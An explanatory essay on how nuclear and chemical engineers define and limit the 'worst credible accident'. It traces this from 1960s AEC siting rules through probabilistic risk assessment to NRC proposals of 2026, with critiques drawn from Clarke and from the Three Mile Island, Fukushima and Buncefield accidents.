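# The worst credible accident as the limit of safety analysis

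## What does it mean to design for the worst credible accident?

A nuclear reactor or chemical plant can fail in more ways than its designers can list, and a few of those failures would defeat any protection they could afford to build. Engineers in both industries therefore choose the worst accident they find believable for the plant, show that it would not seriously harm people outside, and provide less protection, or none, against anything worse.

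The designers of a water-cooled power reactor, for example, assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps in two, the plant loses its electricity supply, and one vital pump or generator fails to start. The plant must cope with all three failures at once. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) recounts that reactor experts in the early 1960s designed no safeguards against the bursting of the thick steel vessel around the reactor's core because they considered this failure not credible.

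The broken pipe is the *initiating event*, the first failure or outside shock in a chain that could end in an accident. It leads to a *loss-of-coolant accident*, in which the water cooling the core drains out through the break. If the reactor fails, the last barrier is the *containment*, a sealed building meant to hold the radioactive material. Nuclear engineers came to use the term *maximum credible accident* for the most harmful accident that analysts accept as believable for a given plant. Chemical engineers often say "worst credible case". A *design-basis accident* is any accident that the owner must show the safety systems can withstand before the plant gets its licence. *Beyond-design-basis events* are those that analysts judged too unlikely, or never considered, when they chose the design-basis accidents. Analysts express accident frequencies per *reactor-year*, which is one reactor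 operating for one year. At one in a million per reactor-year, 100 reactors would have one such accident every 10,000 years on average.

### From a broken pipe to a distance in miles

The method took its standard form at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power until 1975. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), written for the AEC, describes the method. The analyst works through the foreseeable accidents and postulates one whose hazard no other credible accident would exceed. For water-cooled reactors, this was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe. A runaway power surge could also burst the piping, but only after the control mechanisms and the pressure-relief systems had both failed, whereas a pipe could simply break without any earlier failure. DiNunno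 and colleagues assumed a clean break even though they thought it extremely unlikely.

With the water gone, the fuel can melt even though the chain reaction has stopped, because the fission products (the radioactive fragments of split uranium) keep giving off heat. Nobody could predict how much of this material would reach the containment air, so the AEC fixed the amounts the analyst assumes: all of the noble gases, half of the halogens, including iodine, and 1 percent of the solids. That came to about 15 percent of the radioactivity in the core. Half of the released iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building, and the rest leaks out with the air at 0.1 percent a day.

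The remaining assumptions tend to be pessimistic. The analysis assumes that the leak never slows, although falling pressure would slow it, and this assumption alone could overstate the doses by a factor of five to ten. It ignores sprays and filters, which could cut the iodine by a factor of ten to a thousand. It also assumes that the wind never shifts and that the air is so still that the cloud hardly disperses.

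The dose at any distance follows from a standard formula for a drifting cloud, which also appears in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, a draft rule of 1960:

X = 2Q / (π · u · C_y · C_z · d^(2−n))

Here X is the concentration in the air at distance d, Q the rate of release and u the wind speed. C_y and C_z describe how quickly the cloud spreads sideways and upwards, and n describes the stability of the air. The AEC set n at 0.5, so the concentration is inversely proportional to d^1.5.

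Under the assumptions, a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat releases about 72,000 curies of iodine-131 over the whole accident. This is little more than 1 percent of the iodine-131 that was airborne in the building, because the rest decays before it can leak. Someone who stands ten miles downwind until the cloud has passed inhales just under 0.0002 curies. That gives the thyroid a dose of roughly 275 rem, and the other forms of iodine bring the total to about 300 rem.

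Three hundred rem was the test. Under the siting rule, which the agency published with the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962), an applicant had to work out three distances:

- The *exclusion area*, which the owner controls, had to be large enough that a person at its edge would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours.
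- The *low population zone* had to meet the same limits at its outer edge for the entire passage of the cloud.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to lie at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of that zone.

The 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needed a low population zone ten miles in radius and no sizeable town within about thirteen miles. An owner whose site did not meet these requirements could look for another site, or add safeguards and argue that they compensated for the shorter distances.

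Designers also sized the equipment inside the plant for the same pipe break. The siting analysis assumed that the core melted, but the designers had to show that the emergency core cooling system, which pumps replacement water into the reactor, would prevent a meltdown. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, explains how the requirements followed. The flow through the largest pipe determined how much water the system had to replace, and how fast. Because designers also had to assume a power cut and the failure of the most critical active component, in practice everything needed a backup. The escaping water would flash into steam, so the containment had to be large and strong enough to withstand the pressure, with thick steel inside thicker concrete. Regulators eventually added more than a dozen other design-basis accidents, but the large loss-of-coolant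 accident remained the hardest and most expensive to design for.

### Consequences without probabilities

The AEC's early reactors stood on remote government land, where distance provided most of the protection. Utilities wanted theirs near the cities that would buy the electricity. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from any population, while accepting that engineered safeguards could handle such an accident would have allowed them anywhere. Regulators considered both positions unrealistic, and the maximum credible accident was the middle ground.

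A reliable probability would have offered another solution, and the AEC's advisers had wanted one for years. In 1950 its safety committee said that it would worry less about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, if someone could show that a disaster was a one-in-a-million event. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried and failed because it had too little operating experience and computing power, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). There was also little accident data to work from. McCullough, Mills and Teller observed in an early paper on reactor safety that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences.

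The consequences of an accident were easier to estimate than its probability. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory completed a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Congress had asked for it while deciding how to insure the new industry. WASH-740 assumed that both cooling and containment failed at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, and estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. A poll of experts put the likelihood at around one in a million per reactor-year, but some refused to give a figure because they thought it would mean nothing. The AEC conceded, in a passage that Wellock quotes, that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

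When Brookhaven updated the study in 1965 for the larger reactors then under construction, the estimated death toll rose to 45,000. One contractor, working from sparse data, could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged these figures useless, and the agency did not publish the update. Regulators cannot decide where to put a reactor using an estimate that could be off by a dozen orders of magnitude, whereas a postulated accident at least gives them an answer.

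Clifford Beck, head of the AEC's hazards-evaluation branch, turned the idea into a calculation. Until then the agency had judged sites one at a time, and a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, showed the weakness of that approach. By the applicant's own figures, a person at the site boundary could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid in eight hours. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, endorsed the site in 1958 with conditions, and the commissioners then asked what standard it had applied. In the discussion, one member said the committee always assumed the maximum credible accident would happen and had never examined how probable it was.

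Beck's 1960 proposal defined the maximum credible accident and derived distances from it. His own advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned in an October letter, *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), that nobody could prove the chosen numbers by experiment and that publishing them would create "a false sense of positiveness". They called the reasoning behind their own estimate of the release "admittedly loose". Beck granted that his figures were arbitrary, but he thought a published calculation was better than undisclosed judgement, and he expected applicants to do useful research in trying to "beat the system".

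The two sides settled on a guide instead of a binding rule, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) moved the sample calculation into the separate paper by DiNunno and colleagues. The negotiators also removed the phrase "maximum credible accident", but the idea remained in a footnote, where the AEC told applicants to base the release on a major accident with "potential hazards not exceeded by those from any accident considered credible". The AEC did not say how improbable an accident had to be before it stopped being credible, or who would decide.

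Mazuzan and Walker checked the finished method against three reactors that the AEC had already approved:

| Reactor | Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion distance in miles: calculated / actual | Miles to population centre: calculated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 9.9 / 14 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 0.48 / 0.3 | 9.9 / 17 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 2.0 / 20 |

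Indian Point did not meet the exclusion distance, but the AEC accepted its unusual double containment as compensation. The close fit at other sites is weak evidence that the distances were safe, because DiNunno and colleagues had set out to produce results consistent with existing practice. The dose limits also had a weak basis. The 25 rem figure came from a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, and Mazuzan and Walker describe the 300 rem limit for the thyroid as completely arbitrary. Both figures were reference values for comparing sites, and the AEC insisted that neither was an acceptable dose for the public. CustomsMobile's online copy of the federal code still includes a 25 rem test.

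The AEC acknowledged in the siting rule that accidents more hazardous than the worst credible one were conceivable, though highly improbable, and it required the extra distance to large towns partly for that reason. Its advisers had asked for this precaution in 1960, saying that even an accident nobody considered credible should not kill a catastrophic number of people.

### The China syndrome

All of these distances depended on the containment building staying intact. In the worked example, almost all the iodine decays inside the containment, and DiNunno and colleagues noted that the consequences would grow by many orders of magnitude if the containment failed at the outset. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had admitted in 1960 that it "tacitly assumed" the outermost barrier would hold. The specialists had good reason to expect this for small reactors, even if the core melted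 and reached the containment floor.

That confidence gave way in the summer of 1966, when the committee reviewed applications for a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point. The new Indian Point unit would be three times the size of the first. Larger cores produce more heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If the emergency cooling failed, the fuel might melt through the steel vessel and the concrete foundation into the ground, which engineers jokingly called the "China syndrome". A melted core could therefore breach the containment, though the two had previously seemed to be separate failures.

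Walker describes a sharp disagreement over what to do. Several members of the committee wanted the industry to develop, within about two years, reactors that could withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed. They drafted a letter to the AEC saying so. The commissioners feared the letter's effect on the public and the industry, so they asked the members to hold it back, and they set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. General Electric offered an improved cooling system. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel but did not regard it as a proven safeguard.

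Ergen's group concluded in its October 1967 report that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containments would hold. It still advised relying on the cooling systems to prevent a meltdown, and gave little attention to surviving one. During the drafting, Ergen and a minority of his colleagues had complained that many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". Their complaint was fair, since engineers had tested emergency cooling only in small laboratory experiments, and some older plants already in operation had virtually no emergency cooling.

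The AEC's design criteria changed in the same direction. A 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 version required only a "substantial margin" and placed more emphasis on duplicate pumps and power supplies. General Electric wanted to go further and relax the containment requirements in exchange for more reliable cooling. Beck refused because he wanted different kinds of defences, so that one failure would not defeat them all.

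Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge for many years, later wrote that after this episode "reactor safety became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" In his account, which Wellock quotes, the industry before 1966 had counted on containment to hold in radioactivity during any accident, so that the consequence of even the worst one was zero. Afterwards it could no longer call the destruction described in WASH-740 impossible, and had to argue that a severe accident could happen but was so improbable that reactors still counted as safe.

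Weinberg's "zero" is an oversimplification, because the siting calculation allowed for a leak and for real doses at the site boundary, and the AEC had relied on improbability since WASH-740. But before 1966 improbability was an extra reassurance, since everyone expected the containment building to hold. After 1966 the safety argument depended on it, and the AEC still had no sound way to calculate the probability of an accident. Late in 1971 the agency estimated the probability of a major core-damage accident at one in 100 million per reactor-year. A later government report, quoted in *Book Review*, called that figure "highly optimistic".

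## How is it decided which accidents are credible?

Engineers and regulators have never agreed on a definition of "credible". At different times the word has meant that experts believed an accident could happen, that its estimated frequency exceeded some cut-off, or that it was on a regulator's list.

Even specialists who use the term "not credible" at work disagree about how improbable it means. Hill (2019), in *Credible NCS Accident Sequences*, reported a poll of the UK's Working Party on Criticality, whose members try to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions. They ranked eight terms (incredible, unlikely, impossible, not credible, not reasonably foreseeable, deterministic, inconceivable and intolerable) from most to least probable. "Not credible" received votes for every position from second to eighth, with fifth the most popular at six of the 23 votes.

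The group could not agree on a number either. Its draft paper on terminology recorded cut-offs from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10 million a year, and some people used the dictionary definition instead. Usage varied between sites, so an accident expected once in a million years could be credible at one site but not at another.

An overcautious definition also has drawbacks. UK law requires employers to reduce risks from all hazards as far as is reasonably practicable, and Hill noted that spending money and effort on far-fetched criticality accidents can leave less for protection against other dangers. Regulators acknowledge this in their guidance, but operators who call an accident "not credible" must still produce evidence.

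### The reactor that does not shut down

American regulators had to produce such evidence in 1969, in a dispute that Wellock describes. Every reactor occasionally suffers a disturbance, such as the loss of the water supply to its steam generators, and the control system responds with a *scram*, a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, asked what would happen if the scram failed. He estimated that a typical plant needed one about once a year, and that about one attempt in 1,000 would fail. The United States was then expecting a large fleet, so he multiplied:

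1,000 reactors × 1 demand a year × 1 failure per 1,000 demands = 1 failed shutdown a year

All four American reactor manufacturers argued that the event was not credible. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. At that rate, the same fleet would be expected to have its first failure after about 400 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400 billion, and much of the gap probably comes from how they treated shared causes of failure. Suppose a shutdown fails only if five parts all fail, and each part fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all five coincide once in a thousand trillion demands. But one manufacturing defect or electrical fire can disable all five together, and then the backups add almost no protection. Epler included such shared causes in his estimate, and a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at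 a West German reactor.

Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and complained of "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the failure rate between one in 100 and one in 10,000, consistent with Epler's estimate.

The dispute pushed the AEC's staff to state a numerical goal for the first time, though only informally. The probability of a major accident of any kind should be no more than one in a million, and that of any single scenario no more than one in 10 million. Nobody could check whether a plant met the goal, because that would take generations of operating experience. The question of failed shutdowns stayed open for another 15 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the AEC in 1975, now has a regulation for them. Failed shutdowns never became ordinary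 design-basis accidents, but owners must reduce the risk regardless of its calculated size.

### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected to regulating by design-basis accidents. He thought it was arbitrary because it divided a continuous range of possible accidents into those that counted fully and those that did not. He proposed to study "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences".

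Farmer plotted the probability of a radioactive iodine release against its size and drew a limit line across the graph. The larger the release, the less probable it had to be. He believed the public minds one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make the limit even stricter for the largest releases.

A frequency cut-off takes no account of how many people an accident would kill. Suppose a regulator ignores accidents with a chance below one in a million a year, and analysts find two that each have a chance of one in 2 million a year. One would kill ten people and the other a million. The regulator ignores both, although the expected toll is 0.000005 deaths a year from the first and 0.5 from the second.

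A limit on frequency multiplied by deaths would distinguish the two accidents. If the regulator tolerates a ten-death accident once in a million years, the same limit allows a million-death accident only once in 100 billion years. The smaller accident would meet this limit, and the larger one would exceed it by a factor of 50,000. If the limit were stricter for large accidents, as Farmer's is, the larger one would exceed it by even more.

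But Farmer's method needs a probability for every accident, and the shutdown dispute showed how widely estimates could differ. An analyst who accepted General Electric's figure could place a failed shutdown well below almost any curve.

### WASH-1400

The AEC meanwhile had to defend its own judgements about credibility. A 1970 environmental law required it to describe the effects of each plant it licensed. It left out the most severe category, "Class 9" accidents, because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to see the reasoning, and Wellock quotes the complaint that if the AEC was telling the world that these accidents were incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so."

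In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probabilities and consequences of major accidents. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment*. Nearly 60 experts eventually worked on it, and it cost several million dollars.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* begins with an initiating event and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. A *fault tree* traces a system's failure back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and lost power that could cause it, which gives the probability of failure at each split. The analyst multiplies the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in an accident. For example,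 if a small pipe break occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path contributes one accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

Many at the AEC hoped the study would supersede the alarming death tolls in WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted any estimate of consequences and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Rasmussen won him over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million. Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the figure as based more on judgement than on method.

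The draft of August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at about one in 17,000, far higher than the AEC had expected, but found that the consequences would usually be limited. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures. Neither the large loss-of-coolant accident, around which engineers had designed the plants, nor a burst reactor vessel was among the main contributors. General Electric had correctly argued in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

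Critics attacked the final report when it appeared in 1975. Its summary compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with Rasmussen's highly uncertain estimates. Its data had gaps, some of its calculations were wrong, and few outsiders had reviewed it. The NRC partially rejected the study in 1979. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses behind the accident, and its reputation recovered. Engineers now regard it as the founding work of probabilistic risk assessment.

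The study owes that reputation mainly to its ranking of the dangers, which held up better than its estimates of total risk. Hanauer had objected before the study began that nobody could be sure the analysts had considered every way a plant might fail, and that objection still applies to the totals. A risk assessment adds up only the accident sequences on its list, so although it can show that a neglected accident matters, it cannot prove that the list is complete.

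### Chemical plants

Chemical engineers face the same choice when they review a process for hazards. The team can assume that every safeguard fails, so that the reactor overheats, the alarm doesn't sound, the relief valve sticks and all the contents escape. This gives an upper limit on the harm, but it makes almost every process look catastrophic and doesn't help the team decide which hazards to tackle first. Many teams therefore ask for the "worst credible case", and must then decide how many simultaneous failures are believable.

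The EPA avoids the word "credible" and instead requires two scenarios from plants that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. One of these, the *worst-case release*, follows a formula set by the agency's Risk Management Program. For a toxic gas, the owner assumes that the largest quantity in any one vessel or pipe escapes within ten minutes, in a light wind and very stable air. The owner may assume that passive barriers such as walls and enclosures limit the release if they would survive the event, but may not count on anything that needs power, moving parts or a person to operate it.

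The owner has more freedom with the *alternative release*, which must be more likely than the worst case and should normally still reach people beyond the fence. Typical examples are a split transfer hose or an overfilled tank, and the owner may assume that sprays and shut-off valves work. The owner does not have to give a probability for either scenario. Emergency services can use the worst case to see how far a cloud could travel and the alternative to rehearse a more likely accident, without anyone having to claim that the worse one is impossible.

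Inside the plant, analysts still use the vaguer term "credible". Replacing "worst case" with "worst credible case" achieves little unless someone defines "credible", because otherwise that word lacks rigour just as "worst" did. The respondents to the UK poll disagreed even though they all specialised in the same field. A written definition would not improve the underlying estimates, but it would let a reviewer see why a team had ruled out an accident.

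### The NRC's 2026 proposal

American nuclear regulation has the same gap. The NRC uses "design basis events" to decide which equipment must meet its strictest standards, but the section of its rules that relies on the term neither defines it nor explains how to choose the events. In practice, applicants have worked from a list in the agency's review manual. The list was written for large water-cooled reactors and suits newer designs poorly.

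In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt thresholds that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events by how often the initiating event is likely to occur. The numerical cut-offs would go in a separate guidance document. Applicants could justify a different approach.

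The slides for a public meeting in August, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), set out what each category would mean:

- For design-basis events, applicants would keep using the traditional pessimistic methods.
- For beyond-design-basis events, they could make realistic assumptions and treat all equipment as working unless the initiating event had disabled it. They would still have to examine the main uncertainties and any point at which a slightly worse event would cause much greater damage.
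- Events in the lowest category would receive "no regulatory treatment", unless a regulation specifically required their evaluation.

The NRC acknowledges that the change could exclude some events from consideration as non-credible. Failed shutdowns and total power loss would remain under consideration because they have their own regulations. Applicants would also still have to calculate the effects of a substantial release of radioactive material, much as they did under the siting method of the 1960s.

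Farmer's objection applies to the lowest category, since an initiating event could be rare enough to drop and still have enormous consequences. The agency plans to use some qualitative criteria alongside frequency, which could catch such cases if applied for that purpose. Counting only the initiating event also leaves out the likelihood of later failures. A loss of feedwater, for example, is common, but it becomes dangerous when the shutdown system then fails. The NRC considered ranking whole accident sequences instead, but it preferred initiating events because sequences would typically require a full risk assessment, which these licensing rules do not currently demand.

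The proposal was not yet law in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that a narrower rule on reusing government test data was the first major reactor change to become final under the order. In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version of the larger rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The NRC's August schedule estimated publication in December 2026.

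A separate proposal would bring back the term "maximum credible accident", which negotiators removed from the siting guide in the early 1960s. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) describes a faster route to a licence for very small reactors. To qualify, an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose people outside the site to no more than 1 rem, by analysing either a maximum hypothetical accident or a maximum credible one. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, explains that the hypothetical version uses conservative assumptions to set an upper bound, while the credible version excludes assumptions that are physically unrealistic or too cautious. The NRC would also limit each reactor to ten metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, which restricts how much material could escape even if the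 applicant has misjudged which accidents are credible.

### Is the largest pipe break still credible?

The most direct challenge to the old list comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the NRC should stop treating the sudden, complete severing of the largest coolant pipe as a design-basis event. It estimates that protecting against this break costs hundreds of millions of dollars over the life of a plant. The requirement also limits how much power existing plants can produce. In one typical case, the calculated fuel temperature reaches 1,870°F after the largest break but only 1,167°F after a small one, against a legal limit of 2,200°F. If the plant no longer had to be designed for the largest break, its owner would have much more room to raise the reactor's output.

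Their leading evidence is that commercial reactors have operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years without one such break. This is a strong record, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. If breaks occur at a constant rate λ per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

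e^(−20,000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / 20,000 = 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Breaks expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost zero |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 98% |

Weaver and colleagues describe 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as the usual threshold for a non-credible event. The operating record is too short to show that the true rate is below this threshold, because even at ten times the threshold there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no such event. Showing it from operating experience alone would take 300,000 reactor-years without an event, a total that today's fleet of about 400 reactors would reach in roughly another 700 years. Boiling-water reactors have a record of only a little over 4,000 reactor-years,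 which raises the upper limit on their rate to about 7.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

The claim therefore depends on the study of materials and on computer models. The materials evidence is good. The steels in these pipes are ductile, so a crack tends to grow slowly and leak before the pipe breaks, and modern instruments can detect leaks of less than half a gallon a minute. French inspectors found stress corrosion in at least six reactors from late 2021 onwards, and the operator made repairs before any pipe failed. This depends on inspection, however. At Mihama in Japan, a pipe wall wore down from 10 millimetres to 1.4 over 28 years without adequate inspection, and it ruptured in 2004, killing five workers. That pipe was carbon steel and outside the primary cooling system, so the accident is weak evidence of how the main coolant pipes would break, but it does show that an inspection programme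 can miss a problem for decades.

The models give much smaller numbers. For breaks caused directly by cracks, studies for the NRC estimated a frequency of between one in a trillion and one in 10 trillion per reactor-year. Nobody can test figures this low against experience, and like General Electric's shutdown estimate, they are reliable only if the analysts included every important cause. Models from before 1989 left out stress corrosion, though newer ones include it. The Idaho researchers acknowledge uncertainty about very old plants and about several kinds of damage acting together.

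Earthquakes are the more likely cause. Conservative estimates put earthquake-induced breaks at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per plant-year, and whether that is credible depends on the cut-off. The Idaho paper gives several cut-offs, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. Most of these would exclude the break, but the strictest, 1 in 10 million, would not. It is also the strictest cut-off in the UK survey.

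They also cite foreign practice. Decades ago, Germany stopped assuming a complete break when calculating the forces that a broken pipe would exert on nearby structures, and American regulators have accepted similar arguments for almost all pressurised-water reactors. These precedents mainly concern the steel restraints that stop a broken pipe from whipping around. They provide less support for shrinking the emergency cooling system, which has to work after many other kinds of accident.

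The NRC had already drafted guidance that would let owners apply for individual plants to treat some large pipe breaks as beyond the design basis. Weaver and colleagues want a general rule instead, because they think the evidence applies to the whole fleet. The July definitions would not achieve this by themselves, because a separate regulation requires owners to analyse loss-of-coolant accidents up to a break of the largest pipe.

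## What does the convention leave out, and how do its defenders answer?

Farmer objected to design-basis accidents because he thought regulators made too little use of probability. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argued almost the opposite, that modern institutions rely on probability so heavily that they neglect how bad a rare event could be.

### Clarke's possibilistic thinking

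Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, contrasts two ways of reasoning about danger. Probabilistic thinking starts from how likely an event is, and on this view worrying about a very unlikely one is irrational. Possibilistic thinking starts from the consequences, such as how many people might die if a chemical plant exploded. *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay Clarke wrote for the SSRC days after the hurricane, applies the contrast to reactors. A probabilist says a meltdown is highly unlikely, while a possibilist wonders what happens if the plant "has a particularly bad day".

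Clarke wants people to consider both the probability of an accident and its consequences. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he points out that airline passengers know a crash is very improbable and also know what it would do to them, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He makes the same point with life insurance, which people buy although they will probably not die today. The insurance example supports only this modest version of his view, since an insurer has to estimate the probability of death to set the premium.

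His 2008 paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, also argues on statistical grounds that large disasters do not follow anything like a normal curve. Human heights roughly do, so the tallest person in a crowd barely affects the average. By contrast, Mamuji and Etkin (2019) report in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* that the costliest American weather disaster accounts for 16 percent of the losses from the worst 100, and the deadliest explosion for 17 percent of the deaths from the worst 100. If the disasters were all the same size, each would account for 1 percent. An analyst who excludes the largest as a freak event therefore removes about a sixth of the harm, and the next disaster could change the average again.

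This argument is strongest against estimates that rely on past disasters. WASH-1400 needed no record of meltdowns because it used the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. In *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events*, the Society for Risk Analysis similarly replies that many rare catastrophes are combinations of known events, and that analysts can estimate their probability if they account for how the events depend on one another. The dispute over failed shutdowns showed how difficult it can be to account for that dependence.

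Clarke's main example is New Orleans. Engineers had built its flood defences on the assumption that a storm above Category 3 was very improbable. Carl Strock, who commanded the Army Corps of Engineers, said after Hurricane Katrina that they had 99.5 percent assurance. If the remaining 0.5 percent was a chance per year, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years was about 22 percent. Clarke blames a failure of imagination, but he also reports that in July 2004 federal and state officials simulated a hurricane that overtopped the city's levees and forced more than a million people to leave. These officials had imagined the disaster in some detail but still did not prepare adequately for it.

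Clarke mainly criticizes reliance on probability in general, but his book also bears on the idea of a credible accident. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, cites it in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) as one source on how nuclear authorities came to separate "credible" accidents, which deserved political concern, from "hypothetical" ones, which did not. The engineers' rule already involves some possibilistic thinking, since designers work out the consequences of a pipe break they consider extremely unlikely. Clarke's criticism applies when they then use improbability as a reason not to examine anything worse.

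### Three accidents beyond the line

The AEC left "Class 9" accidents, chains of failures worse than any design-basis accident, out of its environmental reviews. The agency accepted that the consequences could be severe, but it put the probability at one in 100 million per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of such an accident in 1,000 reactor-years, more than the American industry had accumulated by 1979, would be only one in 100,000.

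On 28 March 1979, about half the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The NRC's staff concluded that year that it was a Class 9 accident, and in 1980 the commission began requiring environmental reviews to cover severe accidents.

The AEC had misjudged the probability, but some engineers knew about the danger. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company did not send other plants clear instructions before the accident.

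At Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, the original designers allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and the operator, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres. It flooded ground 10 metres above the sea and disabled the backup power, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for more study of the method instead of building defences, and the company reported the 2008 estimate to its regulator four days before the disaster.

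Tsuneo Futami, who ran the plant in the late 1990s, later said that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind". *Risk v. uncertainty* (2011) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who calls this a classic failure to think possibilistically. Perrow's own article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), recommends Clarke's approach and describes the estimated probability of serious tsunami damage at the plant as extremely small.

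But ordinary probabilistic thinking should have been enough to catch this hazard. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) notes that geologists knew of a similar tsunami in the year 869 and that their data suggested one about every thousand years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one. Such a wave would count as credible even under the most lenient cut-off in the Idaho paper, 1 in 10,000 a year. By 2008 TEPCO had identified the hazard and set it aside for further study. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the estimate was reliable enough to require action. A Tokyo court held former executives liable in 2022, but a higher court reversed the ruling in 2025.

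The belief that a severe accident would not happen also weakened preparations for one. Downer describes operators who borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges, and radiation meters that could not register the levels a catastrophe would produce. The emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater, and this omission caused delays. A higher sea wall might have prevented the accident, but better plans and equipment would have helped whatever the cause.

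The chemical industry had a comparable surprise in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. A petrol tank overflowed after its gauge stuck and a separate high-level switch failed. The fuel formed a vapour cloud that exploded and injured 43 people. British planners had treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst credible accident at such depots. Official investigators listed earlier vapour explosions at fuel depots abroad, including one at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983. Planners had therefore excluded a known kind of accident, although the force of the Buncefield explosion surprised even specialists.

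### When the analysis is wrong

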